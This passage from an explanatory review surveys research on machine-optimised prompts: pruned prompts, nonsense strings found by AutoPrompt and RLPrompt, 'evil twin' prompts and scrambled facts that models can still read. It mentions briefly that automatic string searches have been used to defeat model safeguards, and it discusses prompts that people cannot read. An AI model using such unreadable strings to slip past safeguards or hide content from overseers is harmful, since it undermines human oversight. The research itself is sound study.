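A word's part of speech doesn't help much either in predicting whether pruning will remove it. *DiffuMask* (Zheng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the removed words with the original prompts and found nearly the same proportions of nouns, verbs, articles and so on. A rule such as "drop the small words" would therefore not reproduce the deletions.

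The answer labels seem to matter more than most words. Many of PromptQuine's prompts keep at least some of the labels, and removing them lowered accuracy slightly on average. Also removing the cue words before the labels, such as "Sentiment:", lowered accuracy much more. This fits the finding that examples work partly by showing the format and the possible answers.

### Labels that mean nothing

Wang and colleagues then replaced the labels with arbitrary words, so that the two verdicts on a film review might be "Necklace" and "2". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that frozen models can learn a task from the pairing of inputs and labels alone. In Wang and colleagues' test, which gave only one example per class, the models mostly could not. Llama-3-70B-Instruct averaged 58.0% accuracy on film reviews and 50.0% on subjectivity, and guessing gives 50%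 on both tasks.

Pruning raised these averages to 69.4% and 75.4%. Results varied greatly among the four prompts for each task, and the best reached 90.2% and 91.3%.

The pruned prompt for film reviews consists of the fragments ": a, nasty. Sentiment it bweet andical elements. Sentiment:", followed by the new review. It contains neither "Necklace" nor "2", and pruning removed the text that matched each label to a verdict, but the model still chose correctly for 90.2% of reviews.

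With two labels, which one means a good review and which means a bad one is a single bit of information, and the remaining words can't supply it. The model may already have had a slight tendency to connect "2" with a bad review, because 2 can be a low rating. Otherwise, the bit came from the labelled reviews that guided the search, since the search discarded masks that pushed the model towards the wrong label.

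By contrast, a pruned prompt for SNLI, a task with three possible answers, repeats its arbitrary labels "Cascade", "Moon" and "Telescope" many times, often right after the fragments of an example. The model could therefore have inferred from the text which labels go with which examples. The prompt scored 65.1%.

### Less clutter, or a message in the mask

One explanation for PromptQuine's gains is that deletion removes irrelevant detail, which may distract a frozen model even when the example is correct. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that changing the inputs of examples could substantially lower accuracy even though every example was still correct.

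The other explanation is that selecting which words to delete adds new information, much as a person can spell out a message by crossing out words in a newspaper. The theorem that computation can't add Shannon information doesn't rule this out, because PromptQuine's choice of deletions depends on labelled answers as well as on the prompt. Choosing one of 1,000 fixed candidates can record up to log₂ 1,000 (about 10) bits of information about those answers. That is more than enough to indicate which of two labels goes with which class, or to correct a model that chooses one label too often.

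Evidence for the clutter explanation must come from deletions chosen without checking answers. In *Less Noise, More Voice*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed up to 5% of the tokens from maths problems, choosing those on which a model in training had moved furthest from its earlier version. Success on problems that the models had previously failed rose by over 20%. But some of those problems would have gone better on a second try even without the deletions, and only about 20% of prompts improved.

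Zheng and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained a model on successful prunings of maths prompts, and it predicts in about a minute which tokens to delete, without testing the result on labelled questions. They used labelled data only to set how aggressively it deletes. On new maths problems, the pruned prompts scored 77.07% at a fifth of the original length, against 76.49% for the full prompts and 60.89% for random deletion to a similar length.

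The same pruner helped sort news articles by topic, a task it had not been trained on. With a prompt of about 4,600 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 25.37% right, no better than guessing among the four topics. Pruning the prompt to less than half its length raised accuracy to 84.40%. With a prompt of 227 tokens, the pruner deleted almost nothing and accuracy stayed at 80%. Deletion therefore helped mostly by undoing the harm done by the long prompt, as the clutter explanation predicts.

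A small labelled set can make the selected prompt look better than it is. With 200 examples and a true accuracy of 75%, chance typically moves a measured score by about 3 points. The top scorer among 1,000 equally good prompts could then look almost 10 points better than it is, though less in practice because all the prompts are tested on the same examples. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports such a gap for 17 edited prompts, which gained 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning and 5.2 on new ones. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a search raised a reasoning score from 0.40 to 0.80 on the examples it used, while scores on new examples levelled off.

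Zheng and colleagues measured how often pruning improves a prompt. They pruned 800 maths prompts by hill climbing, using 200 problems to guide the search, and tested the results on 1,273 other problems. They counted a pruned prompt as a success only if it beat both the original set of 32 examples and the smaller set from which they began deleting tokens. The success rate was 55%, 37% or 10%, depending on how they had chosen the smaller set.

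PromptQuine's published accuracies come from separate test questions, so lucky scores on the labelled set don't inflate them. But a gain on new questions could still come from selection, because a mask can record something about the task that is also true of those questions, such as the pairing of "Necklace" with one verdict.

Testing a pruned prompt on another model can show whether the choice of deleted words fits only the first model's quirks. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) raises this risk for prompts found by search in general. Wang and colleagues pruned separately for each model and report no such test. When Zheng and colleagues gave their pruned maths prompts to eight other models, accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +3.4 points, with the largest gain on another Llama model. The pruned prompts kept nearly all their value on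 other models, which is hard to explain by quirks alone, but most of those models gained little.

Each explanation is probably right for some of the prompts. Clutter explains the long news prompts well, and selection explains the film-review prompt that lost both its labels. One could test this directly by swapping the two arbitrary labels in the labelled data and running the search again from the same intact prompt. If the search found a mask that made the model give the swapped answers equally well, the pairing would be coming from the choice of deletions.

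## Nonsense strings that imitate an ordinary prompt

PromptQuine can only delete tokens, so those it keeps all come from text a person wrote. Other programs can put any token from a model's vocabulary in any position and keep whatever produces the desired output, and most of the prompts they find are nonsense.

### Building a prompt by substitution

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a popular early program of this kind. The paper used it with BERT and RoBERTa, older models that fill in a blank in a text instead of continuing it. To classify film reviews, the program adds the same few extra tokens after each one, followed by a blank. Some words in the blank count as a positive verdict and others as a negative one.

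The extra tokens start as placeholders, and the program improves them one position at a time. Testing the whole vocabulary at each position would take tens of thousands of runs of the model, so the program first uses a gradient to find the direction in which the embedding at that position should move to make the right answers more probable. It compares this direction with the embedding of every token to get a rough estimate of how much each would help. It then runs the model on only the 10 or 100 most promising tokens and keeps the best one, regardless of grammar, before moving to the next position.

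For RoBERTa, the best string to put between a review and the blank was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". It gave 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for the hand-written "this movie was". Some of that gain may be unrelated to the string, because the hand-written prompt accepted only one word for each verdict, "terrible" or "fantastic", while the program could choose up to five. Going from one word to three raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about 10 points.

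Shin and colleagues also tested BERT's recall of facts, using one string for each of 41 relations, such as a person's profession. BERT's first answer was right 43.3% of the time, compared with 31.1% for hand-written prompts and 34.1% for readable prompts that other researchers had collected automatically. For the position that an athlete plays, the program found "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". The string is ungrammatical, but it points to sport more clearly than the hand-written "plays in [blank] position", which could also refer to a position in an orchestra.

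The gain depends heavily on how good the human wording was. For the genre of music that someone plays, accuracy rose from 0.75% with the human prompt to 55.4% with the nonsense string. For capital cities, the human prompt was more accurate, at 73.9% compared with 40.2%.

A string can also score well just because it contains a common answer. Shin and colleagues therefore barred proper nouns and any token that appeared as an answer in the training data. Kervadec and colleagues used the same algorithm to find a string about continents that begins with "Antarctica", one of the answers. Part of the string's advantage may come from making that answer more likely.

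*RLPrompt* searches for prompts by trial and error, without gradients from the model that receives them. A small network proposes strings and learns to propose better ones by getting a reward when they work. With 16 labelled examples per class, its five-token strings averaged 75.8% accuracy over seven classification tasks on RoBERTa, compared with 68.6% for hand-written prompts and 72.2% for solved examples. AutoPrompt averaged 56.7% with the same amount of data. One string that RLPrompt found for changing the sentiment of a sentence was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

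People have also used automatic searches for strings to defeat models' safeguards.

### Copying the effect of a given prompt

AutoPrompt and RLPrompt search for prompts that elicit right answers. Melamed and colleagues instead searched for strings that make a model respond as it would to a particular prompt, whether or not the response is right. They call these strings "evil twins", twins because they have the same effect as the original prompt and evil because people can't read them.

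The original prompt is p* and the candidate is p. The researchers first have the model write n sample answers to p*, called d₁ to dₙ. They then look for the p that minimises

D(p* ‖ p) ≈ (1/n) Σ [log P(dᵢ | p*) − log P(dᵢ | p)]

P(dᵢ | p) is the probability that the model writes answer dᵢ after prompt p. The formula uses the samples to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the estimate improves as n grows. The first term doesn't change with p, so the search only has to make the sample answers as probable as possible. It can do this without the original prompt.

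Suppose the original prompt is "Name a planet with rings" and the model writes the three answers below. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Sample answer | Original prompt | String A | String B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saturn." | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "Saturn has rings." | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "One example is Uranus." | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

String A halves every probability, so each difference is log 2 and the average is 0.69. String B leaves the first two probabilities unchanged but makes the third answer 100 times less likely, so its average is (0 + 0 + 4.61)/3, or 1.54. A is the better twin by this measure, because the divergence heavily penalises a string that nearly rules out an answer the original would produce.

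The measure is less sensitive to extra outputs. String A gives these answers half the probability that the original does. Even if the rest of its probability went to answers about football, the measure would still be 0.69.

### How close the twins are

The twin for "Describe the star formation process" has a divergence of 4.4, which means it makes a typical answer about 80 times less probable than the original does. Spread evenly over a 100-token answer, that would lower the probability of each token by only about 4%. GPT-4's readable guess has a divergence of 16.3, which makes a typical answer about 12 million times less probable.

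A string would also score 4.4 if it produced answers like the original's only once in 80 attempts and unrelated answers the rest of the time. Melamed and colleagues chose this measure partly because a low divergence limits how much two prompts can differ in the probability of any set of outputs. The limit is √(D/2), where D is the divergence. Once D reaches 2, the limit is at least 1 and rules nothing out, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Four of the five twins they feature score between 3.7 and 4.4, so one has to look at the outputs to know that these twins work.

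GPT-4 rated the responses to 100 twins, all found with Vicuna-7B, a small chat model. Vicuna-7B's own response faithfully answered the original prompt in 71 cases, got the general idea in 22, and missed it completely in 7.

The results depend heavily on where the search starts. When it began with GPT-4's guess and altered it, the resulting strings had a lower divergence than the original guesses for 92% of the prompts. Strings from searches that started with arbitrary tokens did so only 54% of the time.

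Starting the search from a guess also makes the familiar words in a twin harder to interpret. GPT-4's guess for the star prompt includes "the creation of new stars", and the twin contains "cation of stars". These words may be left over from the guess rather than found by the search.

Strings that began as arbitrary tokens are better evidence, because their sensible words can't be left over from a sensible starting prompt. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", a search that began this way produced a string containing "Cuando" (Spanish for "when"), "nuclear", and most of the Russian verb for "use". The search had no information about translation and kept these tokens because they made the sample answers more probable, which suggests that the model was responding to their meaning.

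### Twins on other models

The twins often work on other models too, which suggests that they don't just exploit accidents of one network. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 strings from Vicuna-7B to a range of other models, and GPT-4 gave the top rating to 75 of Gemini Pro's responses, 62 of its own and 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's. Gemini Pro did slightly better than Vicuna-7B itself.

Many of these strings keep readable pieces, which could explain this result without a hidden code that all the models share. One includes the phrase "data model for a driver on a car", from which a person or a model could guess the request. Giving the models only the readable pieces would be a useful control, but Melamed and colleagues do not report one.

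*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* also suggests that ordinary words are the part of a prompt that transfers between models. It found that AutoPrompt strings lose accuracy on models other than the one used to find them. Searching with several models produced strings that generalise better, and these contained more real English words and depended less on word order.

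Researchers disagree about whether strings transfer better to larger or smaller models. *RLPrompt* reports that strings found on small models work as well or better on large ones, while those found on large models do much worse on small ones. Melamed and colleagues found the opposite with Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size.

Both patterns may come mostly from how the researchers scored transfer. Larger models tend to be more accurate with any reasonable prompt, so transfer to them looks good when measured by accuracy. It looks bad when measured by divergence, because the larger Pythia models have higher divergences even with strings found on those same models.

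It is fairer to compare transferred strings with strings found directly on the receiving model, and doing so removes most of the asymmetry between the two directions. Strings from the smallest Pythia model averaged 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 44% worse than the 19.7 from a direct search. Strings transferred the other way averaged 18.0, 35% worse than the 13.3 from a direct search.

### Why the search ends in nonsense

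Several groups have tried to get readable strings by rewarding fluency. *RLPrompt* restricted its search to more natural continuations in a test of rewriting sentences to change their sentiment. The prompts' perplexity fell from about 254,000 to 82, but the score for preserving the sentence's content also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4. One of the fluent prompts for making a sentence positive was "I love my life (".

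Melamed and colleagues found a smaller drawback. When they penalised improbable strings, the resulting twins were more readable but matched the original less closely than the unrestricted twins on 70% of prompts. They still matched it more closely than GPT-4's guesses on 81%. In a separate test, the researchers removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, keeping only those that occurred in a collection of English text. The match to the original was no worse, so the twins don't depend on the Cyrillic letters and odd symbols that make them look strange.

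One reason searches produce nonsense prompts is that nonsense strings far outnumber readable ones. With the vocabulary of OPT-1.3b, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and almost none are sentences. A search that scores prompts only by the model's output is therefore likely to end at nonsense even if good readable prompts exist.

*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) bases a method on Bayes' rule, by which the probability that question q produced answer a is proportional to P(a | q) × P(q). The first factor measures how likely the question is to produce the answer, and the second measures how likely someone is to write that question. Ordinary searches maximise only the first factor, and the paper argues that they produce gibberish because they leave out the second.

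Their program begins with a draft from a model trained to write questions backwards from answers. The program then proposes small edits that replace, insert or delete tokens. After correcting for how likely it was to propose an edit, it always accepts one that improves the balance between the two factors, and sometimes accepts one that worsens the balance, to avoid getting stuck. They tested the program on 371 answers with a small Llama model. The program's questions were the most fluent of any method, but they made the answer slightly less probable than the original questions did.

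When the target answer was "Roger Federer", a conventional search with a fluency term produced "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" from a random starting string. The new program produced a clumsy but readable question about who won an award for the world's best men's tennis player. When the researchers started the conventional search from a readable draft instead, its results came close to the new program's. A fluency term therefore doesn't help much when the search starts from random tokens.

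### Taking the strings apart

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined what the individual tokens do. They had Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token strings that made it write exactly the same continuations, which averaged only about eight tokens. They left out cases where the model seemed to be reciting a text from memory and ended up with 208 strings.

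They first deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the strings, which lost 2.6 tokens on average. Digits, punctuation and code fragments made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that remained. Some of the strangeness is therefore padding, added because the search had to fill ten positions. At least one token could be deleted from 86% of the strings for Pythia-12B, but from only 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the one model in the study trained to follow instructions.

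The last token was almost never padding, and nearly every replacement for it ruined the continuation. It usually leads naturally into what follows. One string about autoimmune disease ends in "they", and the model continues "attack the body's own tissues." In Pythia's training data, pairs like "they attack" are about as common as neighbouring words in normal prose, whereas most neighbouring tokens within the strings never occur together.

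The researchers then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged, with a median of 15 substitutes per token. Some tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

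Melamed and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite. Replacing single tokens with a marker for unknown text disrupted twins more than ordinary prompts, and few tokens could be replaced without any effect. But the marker is itself an unusual token, so replacing a filler token with it may have an effect even if many ordinary substitutes would not.

The anatomy study included a test in which its four authors saw a string and its continuation, then marked the tokens that looked important. Those tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the tokens they marked as unimportant. All four agreed on 63% of a shared sample. This shows that experts can partly explain a string once they know what it does, but not that they could have predicted the continuation. No outside readers took part.

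Even so, the order of the tokens matters, not just the keywords among them. When the researchers shuffled the strings, the overlap between the new continuations and the old ones averaged 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.06 if the last token stayed in place. Order may matter because shuffling splits up words that consist of several tokens.

Ordinary text behaves in much the same way. The researchers could delete 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation. The last token was again the hardest to replace, and shuffling the tokens was just as damaging. The nonsense strings may work through some of the same processing that the model uses for English.

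### What happens inside the network

Measurements of the network's internal activity seem at first to contradict this. Kervadec and colleagues gave two OPT models human prompts and AutoPrompt strings for the same facts, and recorded which internal units each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap ranged from 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and was at most 26 between prompts of different kinds.

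Kervadec and colleagues then looked at the units most typical of each kind of prompt. In the smaller model, the units for human prompts responded to words such as "why" and "noticed", while the units for AutoPrompt strings responded largely to programming terms such as "iterator". They tentatively conclude that only natural prompts use a truly linguistic pathway. However, only four units in each model met their standard for AutoPrompt strings, and they could not explain how such units help to retrieve a fact. The two kinds of prompt also overlapped more in the larger model.

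The same search on OPT-1.3b with random, untrained weights almost always gave an accuracy of zero. The strings therefore depend on something the model learned in training, even though its training data contained nothing like them.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, tested whether the internal differences matter by making twins for 17 openly available models and training simple classifiers, called probes, to tell twins from originals using the network's activity at the last token. The probes were highly accurate even when they used only a few features of that activity. Twins also contain more tokens that are rare in the training data, perhaps because such tokens are undertrained, as "glitch tokens" are.

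But a probe can detect a difference that does not affect the model's answer. The researchers therefore set the most distinctive features to zero and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. If twins relied on a special pathway, their predictions should have changed more than the originals' did. In most layers, both changed about equally, and much more than when random features were disabled. George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models*, a summary of the project, concludes that the evidence does not support a dedicated region for such prompts.

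The researchers also estimated what each layer would predict if the network stopped there. In chat models, the predictions for a twin and its original started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. Some of that convergence is expected because the study kept only pairs whose final outputs matched fairly well, but its lateness is informative. The network is in different states for the two prompts during much of its computation, which fits the low overlap that Kervadec and colleagues found. It could still be using many of the same mechanisms for both.

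### Whether the same output means the same content

Prompts with different meanings can produce the same output, which is easiest to see when both are readable. One question in the test by Nando Tezoh and colleagues was who won the French Grand Prix in 2018, with "Sebastian Vettel" as the recorded answer. Their program found a different question, "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century", and the model again answered "Sebastian Vettel". If the second question had been gibberish, readers might have mistaken it for a translation of the first.

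The same problem affects the strings that Rakotonirina and colleagues studied, because a short continuation reveals little about the prompt behind it. One original passage introduces Robert Humanick of Slant Magazine and opens a quotation from him, which the model continues by saying that the film is a mess but worth seeing. After pruning, the matching string is "pulls Ryan critics embry" followed by a quotation mark. This string may well convey to the model that a critic's words come next. It surely doesn't identify Humanick or his magazine, but it doesn't need to, because the continuation mentions neither.

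Matching 100 long answers is a much stricter test. A string that makes 100 different accounts of star formation likely must convey the topic, and probably the kind of answer, because few other prompts would make all of them likely. The string can supply a description of the task, but not the facts about stars.

Better evidence that a string carries content comes from changing one part of it and seeing whether the output changes to fit. Rakotonirina and colleagues found a jumbled string containing "Phoenix" that made Pythia-6.9B write "making it the largest city in Arizona". When they replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto", the model wrote "Canada" instead of "Arizona". It had evidently used the city's name to produce the continuation, much as it would in an English sentence.

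Such clean cases are rare, as only about 3% of the replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In those cases, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token. The difference is in the expected direction but small, so the parts of a string often don't combine as neatly as they do in the Phoenix example.

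One could compare the outputs of the nonsense twin of "Describe the star formation process" with those of similar readable prompts, such as "List the stages of star formation" and "Explain star formation to a child". If the twin's outputs were clearly closer to those of the original prompt than to those of the similar ones, the twin would carry information about the specific request. If they were about equally close to the outputs of all these prompts, it would carry little information beyond the topic.

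## Scrambled facts that models can still answer questions about

A string can imitate a request to explain star formation without containing any facts about stars. Duan and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the string had to contain the facts. They scrambled short statements, gave them to models, and asked questions about them in plain English.

One statement is "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The scrambled version begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly . seastar collectedthe" and ends in programming commands and a fragment that looks German. It still contains all twelve distinct words and numbers from the original, but in a different order.

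The order matters here because a reader has to multiply two of the three numbers and add the third to find the total number of arms. The right answer is 7 × 5 + 14, or 49, but choosing a different one of the three to add gives 77 or 103. Knowing that starfish usually have five arms rules out 103 but not 77, which would be the total for 14 five-armed starfish and one with seven arms.

### Searching for a string that models can translate back

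For a sentence S, the search looks for the string x that maximises

Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t)

M ranges over a set of models and t over a set of instructions, such as one to translate the string into natural language. P_M(S | x, t) is the probability that model M writes exactly S when given the string x and the instruction t. This search requires strings from which several models can recover the particular sentence S, whereas the search for evil twins only required strings that led to similar answers.

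The search starts with the sentence's words in random order, with exclamation marks inserted among them. Each round, it replaces single tokens much as AutoPrompt does, but it draws candidates from two small chat models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, scores every candidate on both, and keeps the best.

The strings probably look strange because the search begins with a jumble and can change only one token at a time, which makes it hard to move the words back into place. The formula does not favor strange strings, and the original sentence would score very well because a model could copy it.

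When Duan and colleagues had the finished strings translated back, 56% of the invented facts and 66% of the arithmetic problems matched the originals word for word. An automatic check of meaning passed 86% of the invented facts but only 65% of the arithmetic problems. The 65% must be slightly too low, since the 66% that were exact copies should all have passed.

### Invented facts and simple arithmetic

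The first question set covers 100 of the invented facts, most with two questions each. For a fact about a company called EcoGardens, one question is which company launched a new sustainable packaging initiative, and the other is what EcoGardens launched. The researchers marked an answer correct if it contained the right keywords.

The second set is 100 easy problems from GSM8K, which a model cannot solve just by copying a keyword. The table gives the share of correct answers for the intact text, the shuffled words the search starts from, and the finished string.

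| Model | Facts: intact | Facts: shuffled | Facts: searched | Arithmetic: intact | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in the search) | 89% | 55% | 93% | 85% | 20% | 42% |
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 96% | 40% | 86% | 63% | 12% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 35% | 65% | 97% | 21% | 41% |
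| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 73% | 93% | 91% | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| Average of the five models not used in the search | 98% | 54% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The strings also carry information for models other than the two that produced them. Llama-3-70B solved 75% of the scrambled arithmetic problems, while Vicuna-7B, which had helped to choose every token, solved 20%.

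The arithmetic problems are a better test than the invented facts. A question about which company launched the packaging initiative already contains everything except the name, and the string contains only one company name, so a model can answer by copying it. This is probably why shuffled words are enough for more than half of the invented facts. In the arithmetic problems, the words alone often don't show which number plays which role, and the searched strings doubled the average accuracy.

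GSM8K is public, so a model might recognise "Carly" and "seastar" and remember the problem. The shuffled versions contain the same words, so recognising the words alone can't explain the doubling, although a better-arranged string might make the problem easier to recognise. The invented facts avoid this issue because a model can't remember them from training.

The results held when the text came in one message and the question in the next, with the five models averaging 86% on the searched facts and 51% on the searched arithmetic. The small arithmetic loss that the table shows for Llama-3-8B is misleading, because in this format the model scored 77% with intact problems and 40% with scrambled ones.

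Models don't need chat training to solve scrambled problems either. Duan and colleagues gave versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B without chat training eight ordinary worked examples, followed by a scrambled problem. The models solved 38% and 42% of the scrambled problems, about half their rates on intact ones.

*How AI Models Learn to Read* (NUS Computing, 2025), an article from the researchers' university, gives the models' accuracy on the arithmetic problems as about 61.6%. The models actually answered 54% correctly, and 61.6% is the share of their normal accuracy that they kept.

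### Training on scrambled instructions

Duan and colleagues also tested whether models can learn from such strings. They used LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers for turning a raw language model into a helpful chatbot. Many of the instructions were too long for the search, so GPT-4 shortened them first. They then fine-tuned three models on the scrambled instructions with the original answers, and tested the models on ordinary questions.

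In head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4o, these models won 49.7% of the time on average against models trained on the readable instructions. This near-tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model trained without any instructions can also come close to a tie. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B trained only on the LIMA answers won 43.3% of comparisons with a version trained on both instructions and answers. Before either kind of training, it won 2.4%.

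The reason seems to be that a model already connects instructions with suitable answers before fine-tuning. At that stage, Llama-2-7B gave the right answer to an instruction a higher probability than the answer to another instruction 80.4% of the time. It mainly had to learn to produce such answers. Hewitt and colleagues got a win rate of 24.4% with three handwritten rules, which gradually make stopping more likely, discourage repetition and adjust the probabilities of 15 words.

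Duan and colleagues therefore included models trained with empty instructions and with random tokens. Both did much worse in head-to-head comparisons than models trained with scrambled instructions. The table shows their overall scores on MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers.

| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.557 | 0.605 | 0.760 |
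| Scrambled | 0.547 | 0.605 | 0.748 |
| Random tokens | 0.499 | 0.526 | 0.627 |
| Empty | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.631 |

Llama-3-70B scored almost 12 points higher after training with scrambled instructions than with empty ones. For the smaller models, the advantage was two or three points, and it disappeared on some tasks. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.579 on multiple-choice questions after training with empty instructions, compared with 0.552 with scrambled instructions and 0.545 with readable ones. On the GSM8K questions in MixEval, all three models did better with empty instructions than with scrambled ones.

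The experiment also lacks the most useful control from the question-answering test, a model trained on shuffled words. The scrambled instructions worked better than random tokens, but leftover keywords alone might explain that.

In a further experiment, models got better at reading scrambled strings after training on them. Duan and colleagues scrambled 1,333 GSM8K training problems and 654 test problems. Models trained on the scrambled problems solved 31.8% of the scrambled test problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on readable problems and 14.5% for models trained with empty ones. But models learned less mathematics from scrambled problems than from readable ones. Duan and colleagues suspect the problems were too long for the search to scramble well.

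### Finding the keywords and restoring their order

Duan and colleagues propose that a model picks out the tokens from the original sentence, largely ignores the rest, and works out how the words fit together once it receives the question.

To test the first part, the researchers deleted each token in turn and measured how much the network's final internal state changed. In Llama-3-8B, deleting a token from the original sentence usually had a larger effect than deleting a noise token. Another experiment also suggests that noise does little harm. When the researchers kept only the most influential 70% of the tokens in each arithmetic problem, in their original order, four models solved 12% to 25% of the problems. With random tokens mixed in, the models solved 16% to 28%. However, scores this low could not have fallen much further.

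The same four models solved between 41% and 75% of the problems with the searched strings, which Duan and colleagues see as support for their method. But deletion had removed information needed to solve the problems. The shortened version of the starfish problem reads "Carly collected7 starfish5 arms each and one seastar arms." It is readable but can't be solved because the 14 is missing. The scrambled version is far harder to read but still contains all three numbers.

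The evidence about word order is weaker. Duan and colleagues compared the network's internal states for a scrambled text and its original as the network processed the question that followed. The states became much more alike when the network reached the relevant words of the question. However, both inputs end with the same question, so some convergence would happen anyway. The paper doesn't include a comparison with an unrelated text followed by the same question, which would show how much convergence to expect from the question alone.

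Studies of simpler scrambling support parts of this account. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), Cao, Kojima and colleagues gave GPT-4 news sentences with the letters of every word scrambled, such as "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". GPT-4 removed 95% of the difference from the original text with no search to help it, although the words were still in the right order.

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) gave models a finished chain of reasoning and asked for the answer to a hard multiple-choice question. In one set of tests, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning, 69.6% with its words shuffled and 84.2% with the reasoning intact. Accuracy was 78.3% when they shuffled blocks of three words but kept the order within each block, so much of the benefit of word order came from keeping neighbouring words together. When they shuffled the question itself,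 models needed much longer intact stretches.

Shuffled reasoning can also help simply because it often states the answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, found that three large models still got 62% to 90% of competition maths problems right from shuffled reasoning, and almost none from random words. Hiding the answer lowered one model's accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%, even with the words in order. On programming problems, where order matters more, shuffling cut another model's accuracy from 55.9% to 0.25%.

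*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reports that even powerful models often fail to restore the order of scrambled Chinese fixed expressions. This fits the large loss that remains on the arithmetic problems.

### How much of the string is really foreign

Duan and colleagues call the strings "features", meaning that they contain patterns that models in general can use, an idea adapted from a debate about altered images in computer vision. The scrambled fact about GoldMine contains several ordinary words, although NUS Computing uses it as an example of strings with "no recognizable words". A person could probably work out how much the price rose, because the string contains only one percentage. Duan and colleagues report no test with human readers, whereas Zhu and colleagues tried their shorthand on students.

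Duan and colleagues acknowledge that words from the original inevitably remain. When they barred those words from the search and from its starting point, the results were much worse, though they give no figures. They hope a better search could work without the original words. Until one does, the evidence that models share a vocabulary hidden from people is weak, because the models appear to rely mostly on ordinary words that are badly arranged.

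However, surviving words can't explain the gain over the shuffled start, because the shuffled start contains all of them. In the starfish problem, choosing the right total from three equally likely ones takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of information that a random shuffle doesn't supply. The search can supply that information because it scores every candidate against the intact sentence, so it can restore information about how the words belong together.

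The scrambled version of "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative" suggests how models can still answer questions about scrambled facts. The company's name comes near the beginning and "initiative" comes after most of the other keywords, so the scrambled version partly follows the original word order. The string "um nouvelles packstoff" appears between them. "Um" is Portuguese for "a", "nouvelles" is French for "new", and "Packstoff" is German for packaging material. The models presumably responded to the meaning of these tokens, as with "Cuando" in the twin about atomic weapons.

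Other tokens may help without describing the fact. The rest of the EcoGardens string includes "sentence", "grammar" and "Parse", which look like pieces of an instruction to repair a text. The search would keep such tokens if they made the models more likely to translate the string. Duan and colleagues did not test how much these tokens contribute, which they could have done by replacing only the tokens unrelated to the original with random ones. If accuracy fell, part of the gain would come from steering the models, even though the string also holds content.

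## Meaningless system prompts that change test scores

Duan and colleagues' strings worked largely because they kept words from the original. Prompts that have nothing to do with a task can also change how well a model does it. Webson and Pavlick (2021) ran an early test of this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, using natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first.

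They wrote over 30 templates for presenting the two sentences. Some contained the right question, such as whether "we are justified in saying" the second sentence. Others contained a remark about overboiling bonito flakes or a question about whether the text was sports news, and some had nothing between the sentences. They trained most of the models separately with each template, on 4 to 256 labelled examples. For GPT-3, they instead put 16 examples in the prompt.

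The models learned as fast with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. Misleading questions gave mixed results, and the models did far worse with nothing between the sentences. The choice of answer words mattered much more than the instruction. When ALBERT, a small model, had to answer "no" where "yes" was natural and vice versa, its accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 points lower.

Only T0++, a model trained on a large collection of written instructions, distinguished all the kinds of template on average. But it scored 78% when the question in the template was whether the first sentence was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered that question correctly would have scored 52.7%.

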